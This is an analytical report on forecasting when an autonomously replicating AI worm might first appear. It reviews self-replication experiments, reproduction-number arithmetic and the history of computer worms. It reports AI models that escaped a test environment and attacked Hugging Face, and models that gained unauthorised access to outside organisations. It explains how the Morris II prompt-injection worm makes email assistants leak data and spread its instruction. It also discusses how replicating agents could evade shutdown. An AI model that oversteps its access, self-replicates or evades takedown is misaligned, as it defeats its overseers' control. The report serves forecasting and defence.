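# Forecasting the first autonomously replicating AI worm in the wild

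## What an AI worm is and what a prediction about one must specify

A computer worm is malicious software, or malware, that copies itself from one computer to another without a person's help. An "AI worm" is a worm that involves an artificial intelligence model in some way, but writers use the term for several different things. Two forecasters can therefore give very different odds on the first AI worm simply because they define the term differently.

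Published definitions of an AI worm conflict. According to *What Is an AI Worm?*, an explainer by the security company Palo Alto Networks, an AI worm "doesn't rely on code vulnerabilities" and instead manipulates AI models with specially written text or images. *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (Guan, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) describes a worm, built by a group centred on the University of Toronto, that spreads by finding and exploiting code vulnerabilities. *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* (Halstead and Righetti, 2026) is about ordinary malware that was written with an AI model's help and needs no model once released.

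Predictions about AI worms show the same confusion. The three below could all be right, because they are about different things. In March 2026 the open-source developer Christine Lemmer-Webber (2026), in *The first AI agent worm is months away, if that*, predicted a worm that would spread through the AI coding tools of open-source projects. In October two researchers at the AI company Anthropic, Zhou and Freeman (2026), wrote in *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* that small models may be months away from being able to copy themselves across cheap household devices such as Android TV boxes. A sceptic named Watkins, quoted in Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds*, thought that "something as powerful as Mythos", one of Anthropic's largest models, could not feasibly replicate itself because it would need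 too much hardware.

### The vocabulary

A worm needs a way into the systems it infects. A vulnerability is a flaw in software or hardware that weakens its security, and an exploit is code or a method that uses the flaw to gain access. Halstead and Righetti point out that finding vulnerabilities and writing exploits take different skills. Software makers fix vulnerabilities with updates called patches. In 2017, the WannaCry worm encrypted hundreds of thousands of systems within days, using a vulnerability for which a patch had existed for months.

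The AI models in this report are language models. Each consists of a large file of numbers, called weights, that are set during training. The model cannot run without them. Running a model to produce output is called inference, and it usually requires a graphics processor (GPU) with a lot of memory. An open-weight model has weights that anyone can download and run. Many of the strongest models are not open-weight, and outsiders can use them only through hosted compute, meaning computers that a lab, cloud company or other operator provides to run a model and can switch off.

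A language model by itself only produces text. An agent is a model connected to tools that let it run commands on a computer, read the results and act over many steps. The software that connects the model to its tools is called the harness. In *SOCK*, a benchmark for self-replication, Raizada, Chavarria and colleagues (2025) take the view that a language model cannot copy itself in practice without tools.

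### Five cases

It helps to ask where the model runs, what moves to the next machine, and who launched the thing.

| Case | Where the model runs | What moves to the next machine | Who launches it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional worm | Nowhere, though its author may have used a model beforehand | Fixed code, including its exploits | A person |
| Prompt worm | On its usual servers | A piece of text | A person |
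| Malware that requests code from a hosted model | On the model provider's servers | The malware, without the model | A person |
| Agents attacking from their operator's computers | On the operator's hosted compute | Often nothing | The operator starts the agents, perhaps for another purpose |
| Weight-carrying worm | On machines the worm has broken into | Weights, harness and instructions | A person, or an AI agent acting on its own |

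WannaCry is the standard example of a conventional worm. Halstead and Righetti ask how much worse such attacks would become if AI helped more people write very powerful exploits, ones that need no click from the victim and work on more than ten million systems. In their scenario, AI is used only before the worm is released, and they deliberately focus on worms that cannot rewrite themselves afterward.

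The best-known prompt worm is Morris II, which researchers at Cornell Tech, the Israel Institute of Technology and the software company Intuit built to attack AI email assistants. Elgan describes how it works in *Researchers develop malicious AI ‘worm’ targeting generative AI systems*. An attacker sends an email containing a hidden instruction to leak data and to copy the instruction into the reply. The assistant stores the email and later retrieves it as background material for a reply. The model then follows the instruction, and its reply infects the next assistant. Only the text spreads, not the models, and whoever runs the models can filter the text or make the models more resistant to it. The researchers tested Morris II only in a controlled setting.

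Hosted-model malware sits on the victim's computer, sends a description of what it has found to a commercial model, and runs the code that comes back. Unlike WannaCry, it can vary its behaviour from one target to the next. But every copy depends on somebody's account with the provider, which can revoke the API key, the credential that identifies a program to a hosted service. An attacker with a stock of stolen keys could hold out for a while as the provider revoked them. With local weights there is "no API key to revoke", as The Hacker News (2026) noted in its report on the Toronto worm.

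AI agents running on their operators' computers have already broken into other organisations' systems without being told to. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that a model under evaluation had escaped its test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, according to the security company ReversingLabs. Anthropic then disclosed that three of its models had gained unauthorised access to outside organisations during internal testing, as Common Dreams reported. These incidents were not AI worms, because the models ran on hardware that their operators controlled and could turn off. Sourbut (2026), in *Clarifying types of rogue AI activity*, uses the Hugging Face attack to distinguish breaking in and breaking out, which have both happened, from full escape, which he still classed as hypothetical in October.

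A weight-carrying worm copies its model's weights from one machine to the next, or downloads them again from a public site, and runs inference on the machines it has compromised. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) lists three things a working copy needs: the weights, the harness and the prompt that tells the agent what to do. The largest model copied in that study was about 119 GB.

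A worm can count as weight-carrying even if some infected machines don't hold the weights. In the design of Guan and colleagues, the worm installs a model wherever it finds a GPU, and copies on weaker machines send their prompts to those hosts. All the inference still runs on stolen hardware, so no outside operator can shut it off. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) similarly concludes that a sufficiently distributed version of the Toronto worm might keep working after the original attacker had gone. Defenders could still patch machines, isolate infected hosts, cancel stolen passwords and divide networks into segments.

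Some cases fall between these categories. When Air and colleagues gave the task to Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which run on their makers' servers, the models had no access to their own weights, so they broke into a machine and installed Qwen, a Chinese open-weight model. The attack came from hosted models but left behind a copy of Qwen that could run without its maker's servers. Whether this becomes a weight-carrying worm depends on what that copy manages to do next.

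Lemmer-Webber's prediction is harder to place because she does not say where the model behind her worm would run. If it ran on a provider's servers, her prediction could come true in full without a weight-carrying worm. Her worm would use the passwords and access tokens on a developer's machine to move from one project to another. She cites a near miss in which someone tampered with the coding package cline so that it installed OpenClaw, an AI agent program, on about 4,000 users' machines.

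### The event to forecast

The event is this: a weight-carrying worm spreads over several generations on the machines of unrelated owners, with no human direction after release.

The machines that the starting machine infects directly are generation one, the machines they infect are generation two, and so on. Reaching generation one might take only a successful break-in and a file transfer. Reaching several generations shows that the copies can do what the original did, but the worm will still die out unless each copy makes, on average, more than one working copy before someone removes it.

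The condition about owners excludes laboratory experiments. The Toronto worm doesn't count because, although it reached as many as seven generations, it ran on an isolated network of 33 hosts that the researchers had set up for it. Air and colleagues got a model to copy itself through three successive machines on three continents, but that doesn't count either, because they had provisioned all the machines themselves. "No human direction" excludes an intruder who picks each target by hand and uses a model as an assistant, but it allows instructions that someone wrote beforehand.

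The definition does not include damage, and I think damage would be the wrong test. A worm spreading across TV boxes, with the doubling time of days that Zhou and Freeman consider possible, might meet every condition and cost very little, while a conventional worm could cost billions without carrying a model.

Release by a person and escape by an AI both count, but a forecast should give each its own probability. Air and colleagues distinguish capability, whether a system can replicate if it tries, from propensity, whether it tries. When a person releases a worm, the model doesn't need its own propensity to replicate, only the capability and a willingness to comply. Refusals offer little protection if the model's weights are open, because further training can remove them. Escape requires the model to attempt replication without being told to. A frontier model, meaning one of the most capable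 of its time, would also have to get its weights out of the lab and find hardware that can run them, unless it installed a smaller model instead. Evidence about criminals and hostile states is mostly relevant to release, while evidence about misbehaving agents is mostly relevant to escape.

If release and escape were independent, with probabilities *p* and *q*, the chance of at least one would be 1 − (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*). Someone who gave 10% to release and 2% to escape would then put the total at just under 12%. In practice, better small models make both more likely, and this correlation lowers the total slightly, though never below the 10% for release alone. A research team might also build a worm and lose control of it. Such an accident falls between the two routes but fits better with release, since people would have built the worm to spread.

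### Event, date, probability, judge

A forecast that anyone can check must specify an event, a deadline, a probability, and who will judge the outcome. Lemmer-Webber is quite specific about the event. She expects the worm to start in an open-source project that uses automated code review or generation, and to switch techniques from one attack to the next. But "months away, if that" sets no deadline, and she gives neither a probability nor a judge, so a reader nine months later has no rule for deciding whether the prediction has failed.

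Halstead and Righetti come much closer. They asked experts and practised forecasters for the probability of at least one data-damaging worm attack causing $10 billion or more in economic damage in 2026. Their question specifies an event and a closing date, and asks for a probability. The outcome would be harder to judge, because they found many estimates of the damage from past worms unreliable, and two careful people could disagree about whether an attack had reached $10 billion. A question about a weight-carrying worm doesn't need a damage estimate, but somebody has to establish that the model ran on the victims' machines. The resolution criteria are the written conditions for settling such matters, and they also have to define "several generations" as a number.

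### "Could", "is capable of" and "will"

Saying that an AI worm *could* appear means only that nothing known rules it out. This is consistent with a probability of 90% or of one in a million, and no outcome would prove it wrong.

A model *is capable of* replicating if it succeeds at some rate when someone sets it the task under stated conditions. A laboratory can test this, but much of what the claim means depends on the conditions. Raizada and colleagues rank self-replication on a scale from copying a file within one folder to spreading across a network, and a headline about "self-replicating AI" might refer to any point on it. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, tests models on the component tasks of replication, but it cautions that a model that passed every one might still be unable to replicate from start to finish.

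The claim that a worm *will* spread by a given date is a claim about an event. For it to be true, a model must be able to spread outside the laboratory, someone must release it or it must escape, and its copies must survive on real networks against the people who defend them.

Zhou and Freeman made a hedged claim about capability. They wrote that small models "may be months away from being capable enough" to replicate on household devices, and would match the level of stronger models in simplified tests by the end of 2026 if they kept improving at their past rate. They also said, "We don't yet have a full rogue replicator" (quoted in Saxton, 2026, *A language model on the computer that runs my lights*). The next day, *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices* (Nolan, 2026) carried a summary that the models may be "months away from spreading across gadgets".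 The Express Tribune ran a Reuters story under a similar headline, *AI models may soon self-replicate without access to data centers, Anthropic warns* (2026). Both the summary and the headline left out the words about capability, which turned a claim about what models might soon be able to do into one about what they might soon do.

The probability that an AI worm spreads autonomously in the wild by some date cannot be higher than the probability that some model has the necessary capability by then, but it can be far lower. A forecaster could consistently give a 70% chance that small models will reach the capability by the end of the year and a 2% chance that the worm will appear by then.

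## What replication needs to sustain itself without hosted compute

A worm that carries its own weights has to find new hardware and install its model there each time it spreads, and it has to copy itself faster than people remove the copies. An AI agent that attacks from hosted compute, as in the July 2026 break-ins, starts out with hardware and a running model.

### What hosted compute supplies

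A hosting provider stores the model's weights, holds them in memory and runs inference fast enough for an agent to complete hundreds of steps in a reasonable time, and the operator pays for this. The hardware requirements alone prevent a worm from hosting the largest models itself. According to Nolan, some frontier models may have more than 5 trillion parameters, the numbers that make up the weights. The model that Air and colleagues copied has 122 billion parameters and takes up 119 GB, or about one byte per parameter. At that ratio, 5 trillion parameters would take up about 5,000 GB, the memory of more than sixty data-centre GPUs with 80 GB each.

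This arrangement also exposes the agent, because its requests leave logs and it can be switched off in one place. Qu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Sovereign Agent*, an analysis of AI systems that could pay for their own upkeep, call ending such an agent "trivial", since the operator only has to stop the process or revoke its credentials. Somebody has to notice the problem first, but after that the operator doesn't need to hunt for copies or ask other people to clean their machines.

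### What a copy has to find for itself

UK AISI built a set of tests called RepliBench around four requirements for autonomous replication: obtaining resources, getting the model's weights out of wherever the developer stores them, installing the model on new computers, and staying on those computers for long periods. An open-weight model removes the second requirement, but the other three still take a lot of work.

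A copy needs access to a host, usually fairly deep access. In experiments by Air and colleagues, each target machine ran a web application that had one easily exploited flaw and held the machine's login details. They point out that real applications rarely expose such details, so an attacker would typically need further steps to get from the application to the operating system.

The host also needs enough memory and processing power. The 119 GB model ran on two data-centre GPUs, and two smaller models in the same study each ran on one. Guan and colleagues note that the classes of GPU they used have shipped in the millions, but a worm may not be able to reach those GPUs. Air and colleagues say that only a small fraction of internet-facing servers have suitable GPUs, and they think that finding servers that are both reachable and exploitable is probably the main bottleneck outside the laboratory.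 Their experiments did not test this step, because the researchers gave the agent the name of its target.

To run the model, the worm must then copy the weights to the machine, which takes about 16 minutes for 119 GB at one gigabit per second and more than five hours at 50 megabits. The inference software must also work with whatever is already installed there. Guan and colleagues found that their model kept making errors at this stage, so they wrote tools that packaged and launched the worm, and left the model to handle the cases where the tools failed. The worm can still spread autonomously with this help, since people provided it before release, but it means that successful installation doesn't depend only on the model's own skill.

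Persistence is harder to judge from short experiments because a copy has to survive restarts, software updates and an owner who may notice unexplained GPU use. In UK AISI's 2025 tests, the best models of the time did well at obtaining compute from providers but struggled to install themselves on it and keep access.

Finally, each copy needs new targets, and enough of them must have GPUs. The Toronto worm's weaker machines rely on its GPU hosts for inference, so defenders who cleaned the GPU hosts would also stop the weaker machines from attacking. The worm therefore survives only if each GPU host leads, directly or through the weaker machines it supports, to more than one new GPU host on average. In the Toronto test network, 5 of the 33 machines were GPU hosts. At that ratio, a worm that picked machines at random would have to take over between six and seven of them for every new GPU host,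 and GPU hosts are likely to be rarer on most real networks.

### The reproduction number

A small model puts these requirements together. Suppose that each copy makes λ attempts a day to create another copy, that each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, and that a copy lasts *T* days on average before someone removes it. The reproduction number, the average number of working copies that one copy makes in its lifetime, is then

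R = λ*pT*.

Each copy adds λ*p* new copies a day, while a fraction 1/*T* of the population disappears each day, so the population grows at a daily rate of λ*p* − 1/*T*. This rate is positive exactly when R is above 1. Qu and colleagues give the same condition, that a lineage of agents persists if copies appear faster than they are taken down. When the rate is positive, the doubling time in days is 0.69 (the natural logarithm of 2) divided by the rate.

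If each copy of a worm produces one new copy every two days (λ*p* = 0.5) and lasts four days on average, R is 2, the growth rate is 0.25 a day, and the population doubles about every 2.8 days. One copy would become a million in about eight weeks if targets never ran out. If defenders start removing copies after two days on average, R falls to 1 and growth stops, even though the worm is no worse at breaking in than before.

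| New copies per copy per day (λ*p*) | Mean lifetime in days (*T*) | R | Growth rate per day | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4 | 2 | 0.25 | Doubles every 2.8 days |
| 0.5 | 2 | 1 | 0 | No growth |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | −0.5 | Halves every 1.4 days |
| 0.26 | 100 | 26 | 0.25 | Doubles every 2.8 days |

The last row is relevant to the slow worm that Zhou and Freeman describe, which takes days to double. The worm in this row spreads exactly as fast as the one in the first row, but its copies reproduce about half as often and survive 25 times as long. To stop it, defenders would have to cut the average lifetime of a copy from 100 days to less than four. A long doubling time gives people longer to react, but it is a weak indicator of how hard the worm would be to eradicate.

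The model also implies that a worm can die out even when R is above 1. If copies are removed at random, at a constant average rate, a worm released as a single copy dies out by chance with probability 1/R, or one half when R = 2. If someone released ten copies in separate places at that same R, the chance of all ten lines dying out would be about one in a thousand. A person who wants a worm to spread can therefore largely avoid this risk by releasing several copies, but a single escaped agent cannot.

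A worm with R below 1 can still spread for several generations before it dies out. With R = 0.8, a hundred starting copies would lead to about 33 copies in the fifth generation. Such a worm could meet a forecast's condition of "several generations" without ever sustaining itself.

All three quantities change over time. As a worm spreads, *p* falls because more of its attempts hit machines that it already occupies or that owners have repaired. If R starts at 2 and copies choose targets at random, growth ends once half of the vulnerable machines are infected or protected. In the Toronto experiments, the spread slowed for a similar reason as the worm approached the limits of the network. Those experiments provide some evidence about λ*p* under favourable conditions, but they cannot be used to estimate R, because no defender was removing copies and *T* was limited only by the length of the run.

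### How stages multiply, and what retries can do

The probability *p* covers a chain of tasks, and a failure at any stage prevents a new copy. If finding a flaw, exploiting it, installing the model and launching the copy each succeed 80% of the time, all four succeed only 41% of the time (0.8⁴ ≈ 0.41). For the whole chain to succeed 80% of the time, each stage would have to succeed almost 95% of the time. In *Import AI 467*, an issue of his newsletter on AI research, Clark multiplied the success rates for the stages of the Toronto worm and got about 37%.

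A low figure like this is less reassuring than it looks, because a worm can try more than once. If attempts are independent, three of them at 41% give a 79% chance of at least one success, and five give 93%. Saving partial progress helps even more. A worm that makes two attempts at the whole chain succeeds at least once 65% of the time, but one that can try each stage twice without starting over succeeds 85% of the time. In their own runs, Guan and colleagues saw the benefit of having many copies, as different copies kept returning to difficult machines and each reasoned through the problem from scratch.

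Retries can make up for a low *p* by raising λ. Ten attempts a day at 5% and one attempt a day at 50% both give λ*p* = 0.5. But each retry takes time, and the noise it makes may shorten *T*.

This arithmetic assumes that failures are independent. Suppose instead that the worm always succeeds on 41% of machines and never on the other 59%, because they have no flaw that the model can exploit or too little memory to run it. A single attempt on a random machine still succeeds 41% of the time, but a hundred attempts on the same machine do no better than one. Copies also share their weights and harness, so an obstacle that the model can't handle will usually stop all of them.

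Most of the failed exploits in the Toronto study came from badly written attack code rather than from the wrong plan, and a second try may well avoid that kind of mistake. Air and colleagues similarly attribute most of their late failures to transfers that timed out and to agents that ran out of room in their context window, the limited amount of text a model can consider at once. But every machine in the Toronto network had at least one exploitable flaw. On a network where most machines have none that the model can use, retries would help much less, and the worm's success would depend on how many different machines it could reach.

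### METR's model: agents that pay for their compute

A population of AI agents could also run on compute it buys. In November 2024 METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models for dangerous capabilities, set out a "rogue replication" threat model in which AI agents obtain money, use it to buy or rent compute, and run more copies of themselves while evading shutdown. This built on METR's earlier paper *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks* (2023), which defined "autonomous replication and adaptation" as the ability to make money (for example through freelance work or cybercrime), turn it into computing power, and install and improve the system on new machines. The definition did not require the AI to steal its own weights, because they might already be available to it.

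A population that rents its compute is limited by its income. Qu and colleagues say an agent's expected revenue must at least cover inference, tools, cloud rental, transaction fees and the cost of failed attempts. Air and colleagues put the rent for one GPU able to run their smaller models at $1–2 an hour, or $24–48 a day. Qu and colleagues cite an agent that published more than 2,000 blog posts and made about $200 in a week, or about $29 a day. If it had no other expenses, that would cover the cheapest rental and leave about $5 a day toward a second copy. They also cite a 2025 benchmark in which agents completed only 2.5% of freelance projects, but agents have improved since then, so the figure is a poor guide to what they could earn now.

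A more lasting objection is that rogue agents would have to bid against everyone else for compute. Clark reports an argument by the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that compute will become more expensive as models improve, because the same chip will do more valuable work. Patel estimates that a chip able to run a human-level software engineer should rent for over $250,000 a year, about 15 times today's price. An agent might keep up if it earned what its work was worth, but might not if it had to hide and could only do odd jobs or fraud. Qu and colleagues accept that the economics are difficult in the near term, but reply that an agent needs to be profitable only in some narrow line of work, and perhaps only some of the time.

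A worm that runs on compromised machines pays no rent, and Guan and colleagues describe the attacker's marginal cost per new infection as zero. But the worm has to break into each machine and use whatever hardware it finds there, and any owner who discovers it has a reason to remove it. Copies that rent compute can choose suitable hardware and look like any other tenant, but many of them may be hosted by a few providers, each of which can close many accounts at once.

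The distinction also affects what would count as a successful prediction. Agents running entirely on rented servers would fit METR's model, but they would not be a weight-carrying worm because they would not have compromised their host machines. Agents could fit both descriptions if they used compromised machines to earn money and then rented better ones.

### Could defenders contain it?

People who worry about self-replicating AI usually start with the difficulty of shutting it down. Air and colleagues argue that once copies run on many people's machines, nobody owns the population and nobody can easily stop it. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) adds that no organisation has the authority to enforce a shutdown everywhere, so copies that a company believes it has retired could keep running as a "shadow population". *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), a survey of dangers from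 AI, goes further, saying that shutting down servers becomes ineffective once an AI can replicate reliably.

That last claim is too strong. Shutting down an infected server still removes the copy on it, and if owners do this quickly enough, R drops below 1 and the worm dies out. Nobody needs to find all the copies at once. The same objection applies to Qu and colleagues' reply to people who expect cloud companies and governments to keep such agents in check. They say central control affects how common the agents are, but not whether they exist. But by their own condition, a lineage ends if takedowns outpace replication, so strong and wide enough control would also affect whether the agents exist.

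Defenders have some advantages. A worm that carries a model is conspicuous because it moves very large files, loads the GPU, starts new inference software and scans the network. Copies also share weaknesses. Halstead and Righetti recount that an accidental kill switch in WannaCry halted the attack after seven hours, and an AI worm's harness might have a similar flaw. Defenders can also use AI. Guan and colleagues propose adapting their prototype to find vulnerabilities before an attacker does and patch them, and Clark imagines defensive agents that roam the internet like white blood cells.

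Air and colleagues doubt that detection would be fast enough. Their agents moved the weights by several methods and configured each copy differently, and large model files and busy GPUs are normal on networks where people work with AI. Each replication took 30 to 60 minutes, while companies take a median of 10 days to detect an intrusion, according to a 2024 figure they cite from the security company Mandiant. In the model above, a worm that made one attempt an hour and lasted ten days on each machine would need a success rate of about 0.4% to keep R above 1.

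That comparison probably makes replication look easier than it would be. The median covers many kinds of intrusions, including quiet ones, and a stolen GPU running at full load is more likely to attract attention. There is also no evidence that a worm could find a plausible new GPU host every hour for weeks. Still, the required success rate is so low that if defenders removed the worm slowly, they would be relying almost entirely on a shortage of targets to stop it.

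Patching would also be less effective than it was against older worms. Patching the flaws a conventional worm exploits brings *p* to zero on every machine that gets the update. Against the Toronto worm, a patch would lower *p* without ending the attack, because the worm could look for another way in. It also read public advisories to exploit flaws disclosed after its model's training had ended. It could modify its own code after taking over a machine, which might remove a weakness shared by its copies before defenders used it.

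The average lifetime can also mislead, because some owners never check their machines for infections. For example, suppose each copy makes another every ten days, 90% of copies land in well-run networks and last one day, and the other 10% land on neglected machines and last 60 days. The average lifetime is then 6.9 days, which gives R = 0.69 and implies that the worm dies out. But if copies on neglected machines mostly find other neglected machines, R among those machines is close to 6, and the worm would keep spreading there however well everyone else defended their networks.

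## How often computer worms have appeared, and how earlier predictions fared

Conventional worms have already survived on neglected machines. Code Red, which attacked Microsoft web servers in July 2001, was programmed to stop spreading at the end of 19 July, but infected machines with wrong clocks kept it alive until it started again on 1 August. *How to Own the Internet in Your Spare Time* (Staniford, Paxson and Weaver, 2002) estimated that owners had repaired slightly more than half of the vulnerable servers by then. The worm still came back every month after that.

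Forecasters can use the history of computer worms to estimate a base rate, meaning how often a chosen class of event has happened. That history also offers some evidence of how quickly attackers adopt published methods and how well people have predicted new kinds of worm.

The record begins in 1988 with the Morris worm, written by Robert Tappan Morris. Johansmeyer (2024), in *Why Natural Catastrophes Will Always Be Worse than Cyber Catastrophes*, describes it as the one time a lone hacker took down the whole internet, but adds that there "wasn't much internet to take down". Most network addresses had no computer behind them, so guessing at random would have found few targets. The worm instead looked for targets in the information stored on each computer it infected. An AI worm looking for scarce GPU hosts would have a similar problem and could try the same solution.

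### Seventeen major worms

The best data on later worms come from a list of cyber catastrophes that Johansmeyer compiled and Halstead and Righetti analysed. The list covers attacks that hit a significant number of companies (roughly more than ten) and caused over $800 million in damage according to at least one public source. Seventeen worms from 1998 to 2023 qualify.

| Years | Individuals, known or suspected | Non-state groups | States | Unknown | Total |
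|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1998–2004 | 8 | 1 | 0 | 4 | 13 |
| 2005–2008 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| 2009–2016 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2017 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| 2018–2023 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the early years, one person could do a lot of damage with little work. ILOVEYOU, an email worm from 2000, took an estimated two person-weeks to write and infected about 50 million systems. Its author apparently wanted to prove his skill, as did Sasser's author in 2004. Criminal groups had more to lose, and the Ukrainian group behind Conficker hardly used the roughly 10 million machines it infected in 2008 because the worm had attracted too much attention.

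The damage figures behind this list are poor. One source put the cost of the Melissa worm above $1 billion, but the worm's author admitted in his plea agreement to "over $80M", which would have kept it off the list. The bias in such figures may also have changed over time, because many of the largest estimates from before 2005 come from a single security firm, Mi2g, which critics accused of inflating its numbers. The list may therefore include too many early worms. Halstead and Righetti include this evidence in their appendix, but they see no reason to think that the bias changed, and so they accept the downward trend.

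Even so, the decline is probably real. Six of the thirteen worms from before 2005 infected at least a million systems, and no worm on the list has done so since Conficker. War on the Rocks (2025) reports that Johansmeyer has since added four more catastrophes, including the attack on Change Healthcare and the faulty CrowdStrike update, none of which was a worm.

The decline also has good explanations. In 2003 Microsoft introduced an email filter that was stopping more than 90% of spam a year later, and began publishing patches on a regular schedule. In 2004 it changed the default update settings of Windows XP, which raised the share of users with up-to-date systems from 5% to 90%. Ten of the seventeen worms needed somebody to open an attachment or click a link, so better filters greatly reduced their spread. Under a strict definition, which requires a worm to spread without user action, only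 the other seven count.

### Are exploits the bottleneck?

Halstead and Righetti argue that the main thing would-be worm authors now lack is an "elite" exploit, meaning one that works without a click and gives the attacker deep control over the machine. Their main example is EternalBlue, a Windows exploit that analysts at the US National Security Agency (NSA) reportedly spent nearly a year developing. The agency used it in secret for at least five years before a group called the Shadow Brokers stole it and published it on 14 April 2017.

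North Korea used EternalBlue in WannaCry four weeks after the exploit leaked, and Russia used it in NotPetya in June. The NotPetya attackers first tampered with an accounting program that 80% of Ukrainian firms used, and the worm then spread inside each company's network. It didn't jump between unconnected networks, so it is doubtful whether an AI worm that carried its own model weights and behaved the same way would count as spreading between unrelated owners.

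These are the only two worms on the list since 2009, and both came within eleven weeks of the leak. A third worm, EternalRocks, appeared about a month after the leak and used seven of the stolen tools. It did no damage, and its author shut it down within weeks after it got into the news. Prices also suggest that lone hackers can't write elite exploits. Brokers pay $1–7 million for one, while the code that encrypts or wipes a victim's files sells for about $1,000. If lone hackers could write elite exploits, many would be for sale and the price would collapse.

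Still, the argument depends heavily on one leak. North Korea and Russia may have had no elite exploits of their own, or they may have been saving them for spying. Either way, such exploits were scarce. But the leak also shows that an exploit isn't enough to make a damaging worm. Anybody could download EternalBlue, and lone hackers far outnumbered states, yet no lone hacker released anything as damaging as WannaCry before most owners had patched their machines. Even North Korea's programmers made many errors.

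In 2021, a Chinese state-sponsored group exploited ProxyLogon, a chain of flaws in Microsoft's Exchange email servers, against tens of thousands of organisations. Microsoft judged that a worm could also use the flaws, but no major worm followed. Owners had patched 80% of the servers within ten days of the patch's release.

How much of this applies to an AI worm is debatable. A conventional worm depends heavily on elite exploits because it has to use the same few flaws everywhere, while the Toronto worm looked for whatever flaw each machine had. Halstead and Righetti accept that a worm might get by with many weaker exploits, or by rewriting its own code, but they leave both possibilities out of their analysis. So the quiet years since 2008 are only weak evidence against a worm of this kind, because they mostly reflect the difficulty of finding one exploit that works almost everywhere, rather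 than of finding some way into each of many badly maintained machines.

### Shai-Hulud

Since 2025 worms have also been spreading through npm, a public repository of JavaScript code packages. One, called Shai-Hulud, hides in a package and runs when somebody installs it. It then searches the machine for passwords and access tokens. According to The Hacker News (2025), it uses stolen npm tokens to fetch up to 100 of the developer's most popular packages, add itself to each and publish the infected versions. To spread further, it needs a developer to install one of these packages, but developers do this routinely, and nobody has to fall for a suspicious email. Lemmer-Webber expects an AI worm to spread in much the same way.

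Attackers released the original version of the Shai-Hulud worm in September 2025. Unit 42, the research group of Palo Alto Networks, concluded with moderate confidence that an AI model had helped to write its script, partly because the script contained emojis. A worm written with AI help is still a conventional worm. CyberScoop reported that a second wave in November reached almost 500 packages and exposed more than 26,000 code repositories on GitHub in under 24 hours. The repository count overstates the number of victims, because the worm often created several repositories for the same developer, according to Kroll's *Shai-Hulud Returns with Mass Credential Theft*.

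In another large wave on 11 May 2026, the attackers published 84 malicious files across 42 related packages within six minutes. By the end of the day, Unit 42 (2026) had counted 373 malicious versions of 169 npm packages. Akamai (2026) reports that copies of the worm's source code appeared on GitHub the next day.

Halstead and Righetti's base rate excludes these attacks because it covers only worms that destroyed data and caused at least $1 billion in damage. The event forecast here has no damage threshold, so Shai-Hulud is an important correction to the list of seventeen. It shows that people still release worms and that a worm can spread widely using stolen passwords, without an elite exploit.

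### From publication to attack

The table below gives the time between a flaw, an exploit or a worm's code becoming public and somebody using it in a worm in the wild. *Status of cell phone malware in 2007* (Hypponen, 2007) describes Cabir, a worm that spread between phones over Bluetooth. A group of hobbyists called 29A wrote it to show that it could be done, and its author posted the code on a website without releasing the worm. Within weeks, somebody else had downloaded the code and released the worm in Southeast Asia.

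| What became public | Date | Worm in the wild | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| The flaw behind Code Red | 18 June 2001 | Code Red, 13 July 2001 | 25 days |
| The flaw behind SQL Slammer | July 2002 | SQL Slammer, 25 January 2003 | About 6 months |
| Cabir's code | June 2004 | Cabir | Weeks |
| EternalBlue | 14 April 2017 | WannaCry, 12 May 2017 | 28 days |
| EternalBlue | 14 April 2017 | NotPetya, 27 June 2017 | 74 days |
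| ProxyLogon | 2021 | No major worm | – |
| An iPhone exploit that needed no click | 2023 | No major worm | – |
| Shai-Hulud's code | 12 May 2026 | Copycat attacks | Short, but undated |

When a worm did follow, it usually appeared within weeks. The 74 days counted for NotPetya may be an underestimate, because Russia's hackers had started work on it in December 2016 and may have had the stolen exploits by February 2017.

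The table does not show that an AI worm should have appeared within weeks of the June 2026 demonstration. It makes flaws look more likely to lead to worms than they are, because people remember the ones that did and nobody keeps a list of the many that didn't. Conventional attackers also have to hurry, because patching removes some of their targets every day. No single patch would make an AI worm's method obsolete, and an attacker who waits a year will have better small models. A long quiet period is therefore less reassuring than it would be for an exploit like EternalBlue.

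Whoever released Cabir only had to download it, but Guan and colleagues withheld some operational details of their worm, so an imitator would have to rebuild much of it. That should make the lag longer, though nobody knows by how much.

### A prediction that came true

Code Red took hours to infect most of the machines it could reach. In August 2001 Nicholas Weaver, a graduate student at Berkeley, described a hypothetical "Warhol worm" that would need about 15 minutes. On 16 August Staniford (2001) claimed in *Flash Worms* that a well-prepared worm could do it in under thirty seconds, and told a security mailing list that something like this was likely "in the next year or two".

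The two men set out the reasoning with Vern Paxson in their 2002 paper. They started from a simple model of Code Red. If *a* is the fraction of vulnerable machines already infected, and each infected machine finds *K* new victims an hour when nearly all are still uninfected, then

d*a*/d*t* = *Ka*(1 − *a*).

Growth is exponential at first and slows as uninfected machines run out. For Code Red, *K* was about 1.8. The paper then described how an attacker could speed up the spread by making a worm scan faster, start with a list of 10,000 likely targets, and divide up the remaining addresses so that its copies didn't retry the same machines. In a simulation with 300,000 vulnerable machines, a worm that did all three infected nearly all of them in roughly 15 minutes.

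SQL Slammer arrived on 25 January 2003, a little over 17 months after Staniford's post. In *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm*, Moore, Paxson and colleagues (2003) found that the number of infected hosts doubled every 8.5 seconds at first, and that the worm infected more than 90% of vulnerable hosts within 10 minutes. They called it the first real example of the fast worms that some of them, including Staniford and Weaver, had predicted. The forecasters were therefore judging their own predictions, but the measurements came from several independent networks and leave little doubt about the worm's speed.

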